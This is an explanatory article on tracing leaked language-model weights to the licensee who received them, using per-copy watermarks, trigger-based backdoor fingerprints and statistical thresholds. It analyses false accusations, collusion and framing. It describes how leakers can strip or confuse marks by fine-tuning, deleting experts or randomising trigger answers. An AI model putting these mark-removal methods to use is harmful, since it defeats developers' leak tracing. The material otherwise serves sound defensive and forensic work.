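# Wrongful attribution of leaked model weights to innocent recipients

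## How a leaked model is traced to a recipient

Wrongful attribution of leaked model weights occurs when an AI developer, or a court relying on the developer's evidence, blames the wrong party for a leak. To trace leaks, a developer that gives its model to many parties can hide a slightly different mark in each copy, record which party received which mark, and check that record if a copy leaks. If this procedure goes wrong, or if people infer more from its result than it supports, an innocent party may lose its licence or face a claim for damages.

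RAND, an American research institute, uses the word "weights" for all the parameters, or numbers, that a model learns from its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. They are stored in one or more large files. Anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run, alter and copy the model without the developer's help. The developer also cannot recall the files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this last point about models that anyone may download, and it applies equally to leaked models.

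For some years leading developers limited the problem by keeping their weights in-house. In October 2023 OpenAI wrote that it shared the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Everyone else used an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers. Developers have since begun to allow copies on customers' own hardware. By August 2025 the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos was running OpenAI's o3 model on its own supercomputer, on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). In December 2026 Amazon's cloud company AWS and the developer Anthropic began to offer Anthropic's Claude models inside customers' own data centres. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*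 that customers want this because firms in regulated industries often cannot send sensitive data to an outside cloud. One early customer, the Turkish bank Akbank, has to follow local rules on where its data is stored. AWS also lists OpenAI's models in the same product.

There are other reasons to hand out copies. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase et al., 2025) describes a "semi-open" market in which an owner gives its model to several hosting companies, and each sells the public access to it. In federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without pooling their data, every participant receives the current model in every training round.

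Models shared only with selected recipients have leaked. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but within days the weights were on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model that the French developer Mistral had shared with early customers. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses the Mistral case to illustrate the danger of such leaks.

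### Whose model, and whose copy

A developer might license one language model to 1,000 companies, each of which runs its copy on its own servers. The copies behave alike to their users. One day, a copy might appear on a public website. A party that has received its own marked copy is a recipient, or a licensee where a licence contract matters. Researchers plan for numbers in this range. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents a marking scheme for this kind of licensing and tests it with pools of 100 to 10,000 licensees.

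The developer can ask whether the file is its model and which of the 1,000 copies it is. A mark common to all the copies would show that the file is the developer's model. The trained model's own characteristics might also show this without a mark, since they set it apart from other models. Neither identifies the copy that leaked, because all 1,000 copies share them. As Liu and colleagues put it, proof of ownership establishes that someone infringed the licence but leaves open which licensee did.

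*FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a scheme for federated learning, defines the ownership check and the trace separately. The ownership check returns true or false. The trace runs once the ownership check has succeeded, and it returns the number of one participant. This definition does not allow the trace to return "nobody", so a procedure that followed it strictly would name an innocent participant every time it missed the guilty one.

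Some researchers call the hidden change a watermark, and others call it a fingerprint. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprint" both for marks that a developer inserts and for characteristics that a model has without them. Only an inserted mark that differs from copy to copy can point to a recipient.

### The steps of a trace

The developer first assigns each licensee a codeword, a string of symbols such as 31020501. In the standard version of Liu and colleagues' scheme, a codeword has sixteen positions, each with four possible symbols. The developer draws the symbols at random and discards any codeword that duplicates an earlier one, but this rule still allows two codewords to match at most of their positions.

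The developer then embeds the codeword by changing the model's weights. Liu and colleagues work with mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called the router sends each fragment of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. They train one small package of weight changes for each symbol at each position, sixty-four in all, and they do this only once. To make a licensee's copy, the developer adds the sixteen packages that spell out the codeword to the base weights. The packages should have almost no effect on ordinary prompts. When a prompt opens with a secret trigger, a string of rare characters or invented words, the package for one position pushes the router towards a particular expert. The developer can tell from the router's choice which symbol the copy carries at that position.

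Other schemes place the mark in the model's answers. Nasery and colleagues train the model on key-response pairs, so that a prompt containing the key produces a sensible but uncommon reply. An owner can give each host's copy different pairs. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) suggests using the same test inputs for every user and training each user's copy to label them differently. The work per copy also matters to a developer with 1,000 licensees. According to *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026), making a new marked copy typically requires adjusting some parameters but no fresh training.

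The developer then delivers the copy and records in its codebook which codeword belongs to which licensee. It must embed the codeword before delivery, because a licensee that received an unmarked copy could leak it without being traced. Liu and colleagues also have the developer keep the codebook, the triggers and the unmarked base weights secret, since anyone who knew them could much more easily strip the mark out or forge another. This secrecy also means that an accused licensee cannot check the evidence unless the developer cooperates.

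When a suspect file surfaces, the developer reads its mark position by position. Whoever leaked the file may have trained it further, deleted parts of it or stored its numbers at lower precision, whether to disguise the model or to make it cheaper to run. These changes may leave some positions blank or wrong, so the developer cannot require a perfect match. It scores the string it has read against all 1,000 codewords in the codebook, giving higher scores to licensees whose codewords fit better.

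In the last step, the developer names a licensee whose score passes a threshold fixed beforehand. If no score passes, the developer should name nobody. Liu and colleagues also abstain when the evidence is ambiguous, which can happen when the leaked file blends several copies and more than one group of licensees would explain what the developer read from it.

### Reading from the weights and reading through queries

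If the developer has the suspect model's file, it can inspect the weights directly, which researchers call white-box access. Often it can reach the model only through someone else's website or API, so it must send prompts and draw conclusions from the answers. This is called black-box access.

*Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) compares reading a mark from a model's weights with reading it from the model's answers to queries. The weights can hold a much longer mark and give a more reliable reading, but the developer often cannot get access to them. Queries need no permission from the suspect, but each answer carries little information, a paid service charges for it, and a run of odd prompts may make the operator suspicious. Every query also exposes a trigger, and the operator can then train the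 stolen model to answer that trigger at random. Nasery and colleagues pessimistically assume that a key becomes public, and so useless, after a single test.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González therefore combine queries with inspection of the weights. The developer queries the suspect model until it has enough evidence to accuse a recipient or clear the model. If it can accuse, it uses that evidence to demand access to the weights for a closer look. Liu and colleagues prefer to start with the weights, which they expect a developer to obtain through a court order or a grey-market purchase, and use queries as support. The order matters to an innocent licensee because, when queries come first, the first accusation rests on the less reliable method.

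To read a codeword through queries, the developer in Liu and colleagues' method builds trial copies with different codewords and looks for the one that best predicts the suspect model's answers. Some codeword will always fit best, even if the suspect is another company's model with no mark in it, so they also require the trial copy to predict the answers better than the unmarked base model does. Passing this test does not show where the suspect model is running. An unlicensed website might be forwarding its customers' prompts to a licensee's own server, in which case no weights have leaked.

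### From a match to an accusation

Suppose the trace names one of the 1,000 licensees. Before the developer can fairly tell that company "you leaked our model", it has to establish a chain of claims:

1. The developer read the mark correctly.
2. The codeword is this licensee's.
3. No group of other licensees assembled the codeword from their own copies.
4. The leaked file came from the licensee's systems and not from the developer's.
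5. The licensee released the file, or was at fault for its escape.

Most research on tracing concerns the upper part of this list. *Who Leaked the Model?* (2023) proposes identifying an infringer by checking whether a model's responses to triggers decode to a particular client's key. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* assumes that an authorised user has passed the model to an outsider, and aims to identify which one. The developer would also have to prove that a recipient was responsible at all.

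An error in reading the mark can implicate any recipient. If later training has scrambled half the positions in the leaker's codeword, the string the developer recovers may be closer to a bystander's codeword than to the leaker's. If the file is not the developer's model, any symbols read from it are noise, and a licensee whose codeword happens to resemble that noise has no connection with the file. For this reason, Xu and colleagues include among the basic requirements of a mark that unrelated models should not produce anything similar.

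Even if every legible symbol is read correctly, the trace can identify the wrong licensee. A reading with six blanks can fit two codewords equally well, and one of them may belong to an innocent company. This is a false match, in which an innocent recipient's codeword scores above the threshold by chance. The developer in the example makes 1,000 comparisons, and each additional licensee makes a false match more likely. A clerical error can also implicate an innocent company. If the developer's staff send licensee 212's copy to licensee 221 but record it as sent to 212, and that copy leaks, the trace will read the codeword correctly and identify 212 as the source.

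Licensees can also form a coalition, in which they compare their copies to find where the marks differ and then mix the versions. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González observe that such collusion is easy to imagine, since the culprits need only pose as different clients; one company could do this with two accounts. The mixed copy may carry a codeword that belongs to a licensee outside the coalition. Even though the developer reads the codeword correctly and has an accurate codebook, it then accuses a licensee that never touched any of the copies involved. Causing such a false accusation, by any means, is called framing the innocent recipient.

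It is also hard to show that the file left the licensee's systems. In a scheme like that of Liu and colleagues, the developer made the licensee's copy and can make it again at any time from the same packages. An intruder in the developer's network could release that copy, as could an employee, or the developer itself if it wanted a pretext against a customer, and the trace would still lead to the licensee. Xu and colleagues mention staff with access to the weights and outside cyberattacks as routes by which private models leak, and a developer is exposed to both. Designers of tracing schemes tend to exclude this danger by assumption. Shao and colleagues treat the server that issues the copies as trusted and honest, and Liu and colleagues assume that the owner keeps the base weights and the triggers confidential. Those assumptions are fair for testing whether a mark survives tampering, but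 an accused licensee has no reason to accept them. Sometimes the boundary between the two parties' systems is also unclear. Under the arrangement that Wheatley reports, the customer supplies the building and the power while AWS installs and operates the machines.

Finally, the file may have come from the licensee's servers without the licensee having released it. Liu and colleagues allow for an adversary who gets the weights illicitly, such as by reverse-engineering a product that contains the model or exploiting a weakness in the supply chain. After such a theft, the trace leads to the right copy, but the company identified is a victim. The Mistral leak is less clear-cut. Mistral attributed it to "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer, and whether a customer should answer for such an employee depends on the contract, what it told its staff and how carefully it guarded the file. A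 codeword carries no information about any of these. Liu and colleagues write that a mark should identify the intended recipient of a copy, and that is all the developer learns even when the trace works perfectly.

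## Why false matches grow with the number of recipients

If a developer already suspects one licensee, perhaps because that company's network logs show a very large upload the night before the leak, the developer compares the leaked file's mark only with that company's codeword. More often the developer has no suspect and must compare the mark with every codeword in the codebook. If one of 1,000 licensees is guilty, each of the other 999 could then match by accident.

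The developer therefore has to require a closer match when it searches the whole codebook. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) calculates this for an image generator. Each user's copy puts that user's 48-bit mark in every picture it makes. To keep the chance of flagging an unmarked picture at one in a million, 41 of the 48 bits must match when there is one user, and 44 when there are 1,000.

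Which standard applies depends on the order of events. If the developer suspected the licensee from the logs before anyone read the mark, it made one comparison. If it searched the codebook first and then checked the logs of whichever company scored highest, all 1,000 comparisons count, even if it mentions only one in court. A developer can honestly shorten the list, but only if it does so before seeing the scores. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, suggest leaving out users whom the provider has separately verified as trustworthy.

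### From one recipient to the whole codebook

Let p be the probability of a false match for one innocent recipient. The chance that this recipient does not match is 1 − p. If N innocent recipients match or fail to match independently of one another, the chance that none of them matches is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them matches is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the false-accusation probability for the whole codebook if the developer accuses everyone who passes. When Np is small, it is very close to Np. If p is one in a million and there are 1,000 recipients, the formula gives 0.09995% and Np gives 0.1%.

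The formula assumes that recipients' matches are independent, but even if they aren't, the chance of at least one false match can't exceed Np. This limit, called the union bound, holds because adding up the recipients' separate chances counts any overlap more than once, which can only make the total too large. Codewords are often not quite independent, if only because the developer discards duplicates. If a developer gave all 1,000 licensees the same codeword, either all of them would match or none would, so the chance of a false match would be p, far below Np. *Spread them Apart* (2025), which deals with marks in generated images, likewise gives a limit for many users that holds whether or not their matches are independent.

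The developer can also use the union bound to correct for the number of recipients. To keep the probability of naming any innocent recipient at or below ε, it can limit the probability for each of the N recipients to ε/N. For example, if ε is 1 in 1,000 and there are 1,000 recipients, the limit for each is one in a million. This is called the Bonferroni correction, and it applies to any search that runs many tests. *TextSeal* (2026), a scheme for marking generated text, uses it when searching a document for marked passages. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a refinement called Holm–Bonferroni, which compares the strongest result with ε/N, the next with ε/(N − 1), and so on. The refinement would not help a developer that wants to name a single leaker, because the strongest match must still pass at ε/N.

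It is easy to set a threshold without accounting for the number of recipients. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold formula for tracing through queries. The formula includes the false-positive probability the developer will tolerate, but not the number of recipients. If a developer with 1,000 recipients entered 1 in 1,000 and errors occurred at that rate for each recipient, it would name at least one innocent recipient in about 63% of traces, assuming independent matches. To keep that chance near 1 in 1,000 per trace, it should enter 1 in 1,000,000.

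The false-match budget must be split among tests as well as recipients. *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) traces leaks among stations that monitor interference with satellite navigation. It can store a recipient's mark in two parts of the model, and it tests each part for both very high and very low scores, since a very low score may mean that a recipient has tried to invert its own mark. Using both parts therefore takes four tests. A budget of 1 in 1,000 leaves 1 in 4,000 for each test, which must then be divided among all the recipients.

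If the value of p is wrong, no correction will make the result right. The usual calculations assume innocent-codeword independence, meaning that an innocent recipient's codeword had no influence on the leaked copy. If someone has copied an innocent recipient's mark into the file, the resemblance is not due to chance, and p does not give its probability.

### A 128-bit example

Suppose that each recipient's codeword consists of 128 random bits, and that the developer accuses a recipient if at least 96 of them agree with the reading. An innocent codeword should agree at about 64 positions, as if someone had tossed a coin for each. To pass, it may differ from the reading at no more than 32. Karim and colleagues give the exact probability for such a test, which is the number of strings that differ from the reading at 32 or fewer positions, divided by the number of all 128-bit strings:

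p = [C(128, 0) + C(128, 1) + … + C(128, 32)] / 2^128 ≈ 6.42 × 10^−9

C(128, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of 128. The result, about 6.4 in a billion, is the false-match probability per recipient. It does not depend on which string the developer reads from the file, provided that the developer drew the innocent recipients' codewords at random and those codewords did not influence the file.

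This figure is comfortable if the mark is intact. But suppose the leaker has trained the model further, and each bit now has a one-in-four chance of being read wrongly. The leaker's codeword then agrees with the reading at 96 positions on average, so it passes the threshold only about 55% of the time. To catch the leaker about 96% of the time, the developer must lower the threshold to 88, which raises p to 1.33 in 100,000, some 2,000 times its earlier value.

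| Recipients | Chance of at least one false match, threshold 96 | Chance of at least one false match, threshold 88 | Threshold that keeps the whole codebook within 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 7,500 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 156,000 | 1.3% | 92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.64% | almost certain | 98 |

With a million recipients and a threshold of 88, Np is about 13, so the developer should expect about 13 innocent recipients to pass. Np is above 1 here, so it can no longer be read as a probability. Naming only the highest scorer helps, but not enough, because the closest of a million innocent codewords will typically agree at about 91 positions, and the leaker's damaged codeword agrees at 91 or fewer in about 18% of cases.

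Longer codewords can make up for damage. Karim and colleagues calculate the length needed under a far stricter standard, a false-match probability of 2^−128 per recipient. If every bit survives, 128 bits are enough. If each bit survives with probability 95% and the test must still recognise the right codeword 95% of the time, the codeword needs 202 bits. At 93% survival, it needs 233.

In some designs, adding recipients damages the marks directly. Karim and colleagues also put a public 128-bit mark for every participant into one shared model, to show who contributed to it. These marks interfere with one another because they share the same weights. In their image-classification experiments, the share of a participant's bits that survived fell from nearly all with 5 participants to 76% with 40. The secret marks they add to individual copies do not interfere with one another, because each copy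 carries only one.

### The number of files

A developer that looks for leaks will scan more than one file. Scanning S files against N codewords takes N × S comparisons and should produce NSp false matches on average. In the 128-bit example, with 1,000 recipients and a threshold of 96, scanning 100,000 unrelated models from public websites would produce an average of 0.64 false matches. To keep the chance of a false match across the whole scan within 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to raise the threshold to 102, compared with 92 for a single file.

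A developer can run far fewer traces by checking ownership first and tracing only the files that pass. It still has to count the traces it runs. Karim and colleagues limit the chance of naming an innocent recipient to 1 in 1,000 for each investigation, and note that repeated investigations need a separate limit on the total risk. Fifty investigations at that level could raise the chance of naming at least one innocent recipient to 5%.

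Scanning also exposes a weakness in the calculation of p, which averages over all the codebooks the developer might have drawn, although in practice the developer draws one and uses it for years. If unmarked models tend to produce similar readings, scans will repeatedly flag a licensee whose codeword happens to resemble those readings. Fernandez and colleagues saw this similarity with images, where the bits their decoder read from unmarked pictures were strongly biased and correlated. They had to transform the decoder's output before the coin-toss calculation applied.

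Even a slight bias toward agreement makes false matches much more likely. Jiang and colleagues allow for this bias by letting each bit of an innocent codeword agree with probability 0.5 + γ, and in one calculation they set γ to 0.05. In the 128-bit example, each bit would then agree 55% of the time instead of 50%. With the threshold at 96, the false-match probability per recipient rises from 6.4 in a billion to 2.3 in a million, about 360 times as high.

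### Recipients with similar codewords

Two recipients' codewords may also lie close to each other. The chance of this depends on the number of pairs, which is N(N − 1)/2 for N recipients. Two random 128-bit codewords agree at 96 or more positions with the same probability as before, 6.42 × 10^−9. Ten recipients form 45 pairs, so the risk is negligible. A thousand recipients form 499,500 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair is this close is about 0.3%. A million recipients form about 500 billion pairs, of which about 3,200 will be this close.

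Suppose that one member of such a pair leaks an undamaged copy. Both companies pass the threshold, but the leaker scores 128 and the innocent company scores 96, so the developer can tell them apart. Damage narrows the gap. Karim and colleagues prove that the nearest codeword is always the right one if the number of misread bits is less than half the distance between the closest two codewords. If those two differ at 32 positions, the guarantee covers up to 15 misread bits. Beyond that, the outcome depends on where the errors fall. If each bit has a one-in-four chance of being misread, the innocent company scores at least as high as the leaker in about one in 500 leaks.

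The developer can prevent this, since it chooses the codewords. Jiang and colleagues give each new user a codeword that resembles the existing ones as little as possible. Finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient exact method, so they use an approximate search. In their tests, these codewords identified the worst-placed users more reliably than random ones did. Codewords chosen this way are not independent, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N no longer holds exactly. The union bound still holds if each codeword taken by itself is still uniformly random.

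### Why the codewords need not become much longer

All these multipliers might suggest that a large codebook needs enormously long codewords. It does not, because p falls exponentially as codewords grow. Let n be the number of bits, and let the developer require a share 1/2 + g of them to agree. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of many independent trials strays from its expected value, gives

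p ≤ e^(−2ng²)

The developer wants Np to be at most ε. This is guaranteed when

n ≥ ln(N/ε) / (2g²)

For a threshold of 75%, g is 1/4 and the right-hand side is 8 ln(N/ε). With ε set to 1 in 1,000 for the whole codebook, the developer needs 74 bits for 10 recipients, 111 for 1,000 and 166 for a million. Each thousandfold increase in recipients adds about 55 bits. These lengths are somewhat longer than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality overstates p. Ruling out close pairs replaces N with roughly N²/2, which about doubles the contribution of N but leaves it logarithmic.

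Damage to the codeword increases the length it needs more than additional recipients do. If damage forces the developer to halve g, the codeword has to be four times as long. Collusion also requires longer codewords, and the length depends far more on the number of colluders than on N.

With short codewords, a developer can tolerate little damage without risking false matches. The codewords of Liu and colleagues have sixteen positions and four possible symbols at each, which allows 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose a developer assigned random codewords of this form and attributed a leak to any recipient whose codeword matched at 12 or more positions. Each innocent recipient would have a 3.8 in 100,000 chance of a false match, and among 10,000 licensees the chance of at least one false match would be about 32%. Requiring 14 matching positions would reduce that to about 0.26%, but the developer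 would then miss a leaker that had damaged three positions.

The same logarithm appears when a developer traces generated text to the user who produced it. In *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that, for marks that leave the statistics of the text unchanged, the length of text needed to identify one of N users is proportional to log N. Their method limits each innocent user's risk of being named to δ/N, where δ is the total risk allowed across all innocent users, but it assumes that nobody has edited the text. They also prove that, for marks that change the statistics, some texts are long enough to be identified as machine-written but too short to be traced to a user. Similarly, a developer could be certain that a badly damaged model file is its own but unable to tell which recipient's copy it is.

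### Counting answers instead of bits

When the developer can only send prompts to the suspect model, it counts correct answers. For the key-response pairs described earlier, Nasery and colleagues limit false matches by how they choose the responses. They feed a key to the unmarked model and rank the possible next tokens (words or fragments of words) by probability. They set aside the most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick the response at random from the next k. Another model can favour one of these k tokens only by giving the others less probability, so its chance of giving the chosen response is at most 1/k as long as the pick stays secret.

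Their Proposition 3.1 applies Hoeffding's inequality to this chance. If the developer tests M pairs and claims the model when m or more responses match, where m is greater than M/k, then

false-positive probability ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With 100 pairs, k = 3 and a threshold of 60 matches, a wrong model should produce no more than 33 matches on average. The probability that it reaches the threshold is at most exp(−14.2), or about 6.7 in 10 million. The exact binomial probability is lower, about 4.3 in 100 million. Both figures apply to one claim about one set of pairs. If the developer has given each of 10,000 recipients its own 100 pairs and tests the suspect model for every recipient, the union bound limits the chance of at least one false attribution across the whole codebook to 0.67%. The search would take a million queries.

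The threshold matters as much here as it does with bits. A copy that has kept every pair matches all 100, but further training erases some of them. In one of the group's tests, a model with 1,024 pairs kept 77% after further training. If the developer lowered the threshold to 50 to allow for heavier losses, the bound on the chance of a false match would rise to about 0.4% per recipient. Over 10,000 recipients, the total would exceed 100%, so the bound would no longer limit the chance of accusing an innocent recipient.

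The proposition assumes that the developer picks the responses independently, keeps its picks secret, and fixes the pairs and the threshold before it sees any answers. To apply the bound to innocent recipients, the developer must also give each recipient different pairs. Nasery and colleagues drop this last condition in their defence against collusion, where many copies share each pair. In one test with 2,048 copies, they gave each pair to each copy with probability 0.243. A leaked copy has then learned about a quarter of any innocent recipient's responses in training. If it guesses each of the others correctly with probability 1/3, it matches nearly half of that recipient's responses overall, and 60 matches out of 100 is no longer remarkable. For that design, they instead compare the recipients' scores and apply a separate union bound over all N recipients.

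The limit of 1/k is also cautious, since the unmarked model gave the chosen response an average probability of only 0.014. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which uses a similar ownership test, instead estimates the error rate per answer from unmarked control models and arrives at a threshold of 22 matches in 100. A threshold that low allows for much more damage to the mark, but it protects an innocent party only if the suspect model behaves like the controls.

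## Measuring false matches and deciding when to name nobody

A threshold protects innocent recipients only if the developer lets a trace end without naming anyone. Some published procedures use best-match rules, which always produce a name because some recipient always has the highest score. In their defence against collusion, Nasery and colleagues prompt the suspect model with every key. Each time it gives the chosen response, every recipient whose copy learned that key and response gains a point, and the trace names the recipient with the most points. *Who Leaked the Model?* likewise names the client whose triggers work most often on the suspect model.

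An abstaining rule allows the answer "nobody". *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines tracing this way, requiring the procedure to return a client's number if the model came from one of the clients and a negative answer otherwise. The method marks each client's copy of a language model by altering the embedding of a different word, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. A prompt containing that word then triggers a preset answer. The method names a client only if that client's word works in at least 90% of test prompts and every other client's word works in fewer than 90%.

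The requirement about the other clients prevents a false match when a model responds to every client's trigger. In the classification tests, all ten clients have the same label as their preset answer. An unmarked classifier that gave this label to almost every sentence would reach 90% for all ten. A best-match rule would still pick one of them, while Zhao and colleagues' rule would identify none of them.

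Karim and colleagues require a second test before the developer names a recipient whose score passes the threshold. The developer must calculate, for the particular string it read, an upper limit on the chance that any innocent recipient would score that high. If that limit is within the budget, the developer names the recipient. If not, the result is an "uncertified lead". Investigators may follow it up, but it has no calculated error rate. If no score passes the threshold, the result is "no certified evidence", and Karim and colleagues warn that this does not prove the copy never leaked.

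### A copy that the developer never issued

Suppose an employee leaks the unmarked base weights. The ownership check succeeds because the model is the developer's, and the trace begins. In a design like that of Nasery and colleagues, with 2,048 recipients and 2,048 key-response pairs, each recipient's copy is trained on about 500 pairs. The unmarked model is trained on none, but it gives the chosen response with an average probability of 0.014. If it samples its replies according to their probabilities, about 29 will match by chance. All 2,048 recipients are innocent, but the one assigned the most of those 29 pairs will typically have 15 or 16, and a best-match rule names that recipient. An undamaged marked copy would have scored about 500, so a threshold of 300 matches would have cleared everybody.

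A marked internal copy is harder to deal with. Engineers may assemble one to test the marks, and if it leaks, its codeword will be legible although no licensee received it. The closest match among the licensees' codewords depends on how the developer draws them. To make codewords more resistant to collusion, Liu and colleagues first draw a separate set of probabilities for the four symbols at each position, and these tend to be lopsided. Two codewords then agree at half of their sixteen positions on average, compared with a quarter if the symbols had equal chances. In a pool of 10,000 licensees, an average of about 21 would agree with the unissued codeword at 14 or more positions. A developer that tolerates two misread symbols could therefore accuse an innocent company even though it uses a threshold.

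The developer can avoid this by entering every internal copy in the codebook, as though it were a licensee's. It can also treat blanks and contradictions differently. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, deleting an expert tends to leave a position blank and is unlikely to put a different symbol there. Two clear symbols that contradict a licensee's codeword are therefore evidence in that licensee's favour.

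### A model from another developer

If the ownership check wrongly succeeds, or nobody runs it, the developer may trace an unrelated model. Liu and colleagues' scheme, PPMoE, guards against this by comparing the suspect model with the unmarked base model.

To read a position from the file, the developer sends 24 prompts containing that position's trigger to both the suspect model and the base model, and counts how often each router selects the expert designated for each symbol. A symbol counts as present if the suspect model's router selects its expert clearly more often than the base model's router does. For OLMoE, a small model whose router picks eight experts out of 64, the threshold is nine more selections in 24 prompts. Liu and colleagues avoid designating the base model's most popular experts, because ordinary prompts would activate them and produce false readings.

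Both precautions assume that an innocent suspect resembles the base model. But an independently trained model of the same design has its own set of frequently used experts. In the extreme case, its router might send the last token of every prompt, where the developer takes its reading, to the same eight experts. Each of the 64 designated experts would then have a one-in-eight chance of being selected every time, and the developer would read about eight symbols from an unmarked model. Liu and colleagues classify a model as watermarked if even one position carries a symbol.

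When the developer can only send prompts, it compares the best-fitting trial copy with the base model, as described earlier. For each position, it averages the following quantity over the answers y:

log [p_base(y) / p_trial(y)]

Here p_base and p_trial are the probabilities that the base model and the trial copy give to an answer. The developer accepts the symbol only if the average is negative, meaning the trial copy predicted the answers better. Liu and colleagues ran this test on their five unmarked base models and found no false positives. However, when the suspect is the base model itself and the developer can see its full probabilities, this average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and can never be negative. The base models therefore could not have produced a false positive in that setting.

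Another company's model has no such protection. Suppose that, at each position, the base model and the four possible trial versions are equally likely to predict its answers best. Because the developer compares the best of the four with the base model, that version wins four times out of five, and the developer would accept about 13 of the sixteen symbols. Testing unrelated models would show how realistic this is, but Liu and colleagues' only unmarked controls are the base models.

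### A mark that is mostly erased

Liu and colleagues tested PPMoE on undamaged copies of five models, using pools of 100 to 10,000 licensees and ten trials for each pool. They identified every copy from its file, both from the router's choices and from the weights. To read the weights, the developer subtracts the base weights from the suspect's and calculates how much of each of the 64 packages the difference contains. Packages that belonged to the copy scored above 0.9998 and the others about 0.0001, so the threshold of 0.5 leaves a wide margin. Liu and colleagues also recovered 234 of 240 complete codewords through queries that returned only text, and 239 of 240 when the service also revealed its probabilities.

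They then imitated a leaker who suspects that the mark depends on the least-used experts in the marked layers and deletes some of them. With a quarter of these experts deleted, the routing read recovered 69% to 77% of the symbols, depending on the model, and still identified at least 90.1% of copies with 10,000 licensees. With half deleted, it recovered 33% to 59% of the symbols and identified 12.3% to 72.9% of copies. The weight read still identified every copy, because deleting experts doesn't remove the packages added elsewhere in the model.

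The routing read fails because too few symbols remain to tell licensees apart. If five symbols survive and each is equally likely to be any of four values, one codeword in 1,024 matches all five by chance. In a pool of 10,000, about ten innocent licensees would fit the reading as well as the leaker does.

Liu and colleagues report only the share of copies they attributed correctly. They do not say how often the failures named a wrong licensee rather than nobody, which matters more to an accused company. At an identification rate of 12.3%, the developer might have accused an innocent licensee in as many as seven traces out of eight, or in none. Their policy is to abstain when the evidence is ambiguous, but they state it when discussing blended copies and give no rule for a tie caused by damage to a single copy. They recommend the weight read as further confirmation, which would catch such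 errors if the developer has the file.

A strict rule for abstaining can also miss real leakers. Under the union bound, a developer with 10,000 licensees needs 12 legible symbols, all matching, to keep the chance of an accidental match anywhere in the codebook at or below 1 in 1,000. With a quarter of the experts removed, only 11 or 12 symbols survive on average, so this rule would often name nobody where the routing read usually found the leaker. The calculation assumes that all symbols are equally common. With Liu and colleagues' uneven probabilities, the developer would need 24 matching symbols, more than a codeword has, unless it gave extra weight to rare ones.

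The full scheme in *Who Leaked the Model?* gives every client's triggers their own target answer. To show why this is necessary, the paper reports an experiment without that component, in which 100 clients had to share the ten answers of an ordinary image classifier. The triggers still worked 81% of the time, but the trace found the right client in only 6% of cases. Since the rule always names someone, it named an innocent client in the other 94%. The full scheme made no such errors, even with 600 clients. The paper also defines a "collision" as a case in which several clients pass the ownership threshold. A developer could have used that definition to decide when to name nobody, but the tracing rule doesn't use it.

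### What a test without errors can show

Suppose that a developer runs its trace on n unrelated models and never names anyone. This does not show that the false-accusation probability is zero. If the true probability per model is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and the approximation is good once n reaches a few dozen. If the true probability were above this limit, a run without errors would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is therefore about 6% after fifty tests without errors and 0.3% after a thousand. After five, the number of base models in Liu and colleagues' control group, it is 45%, even if the developer regards those five as typical of innocent models.

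The tests must also resemble the case in which the developer intends to rely on them. Liu and colleagues identify all 10,000 copies in a pool, so the rule gives a limit of about 3 in 10,000 for misidentifying undamaged, issued copies of that model, but no limit for damaged copies or unrelated models. Making 10,000 comparisons with one unrelated model does not provide 10,000 independent tests, because every comparison uses the same string read from that model, and that string may be unusual.

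A developer can run many more trials by comparing a fixed reading with decoys, which are codewords it never issued. To support a false-match probability of at most 1 in 10 million per recipient, and so at most 1 in 1,000 across a codebook of 10,000, it would need to test about 30 million decoys without a match. A computer can compare that many short strings quickly, but nobody could assemble 30 million independently trained models. The developer must draw the decoys in the same way as the real codewords. Like the earlier calculations of p, decoys cover only accidental resemblance, not a mark that someone has copied into the file.

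### How similar innocent recipients look

A high score means little until the developer knows what scores innocent recipients get, and the average innocent score is not enough. Zhao and colleagues report the average rate at which a client's copy responds to the other clients' triggers, but their rule depends on the highest of those rates. With nine other clients, an average of 10% could mean 10% for each, or 90% for one and 0% for the rest.

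Karim and colleagues tested leaked copies that each came from a single recipient, comparing every recipient's secret 512-bit codeword with the bits read from the copy. With 10 recipients, the leaker's codeword differed at 12% to 15% of positions and the closest innocent recipient's at 29% to 31%. With 40 recipients, the figures were 5% to 6% for the leaker and 25% to 26% for the closest innocent recipient.

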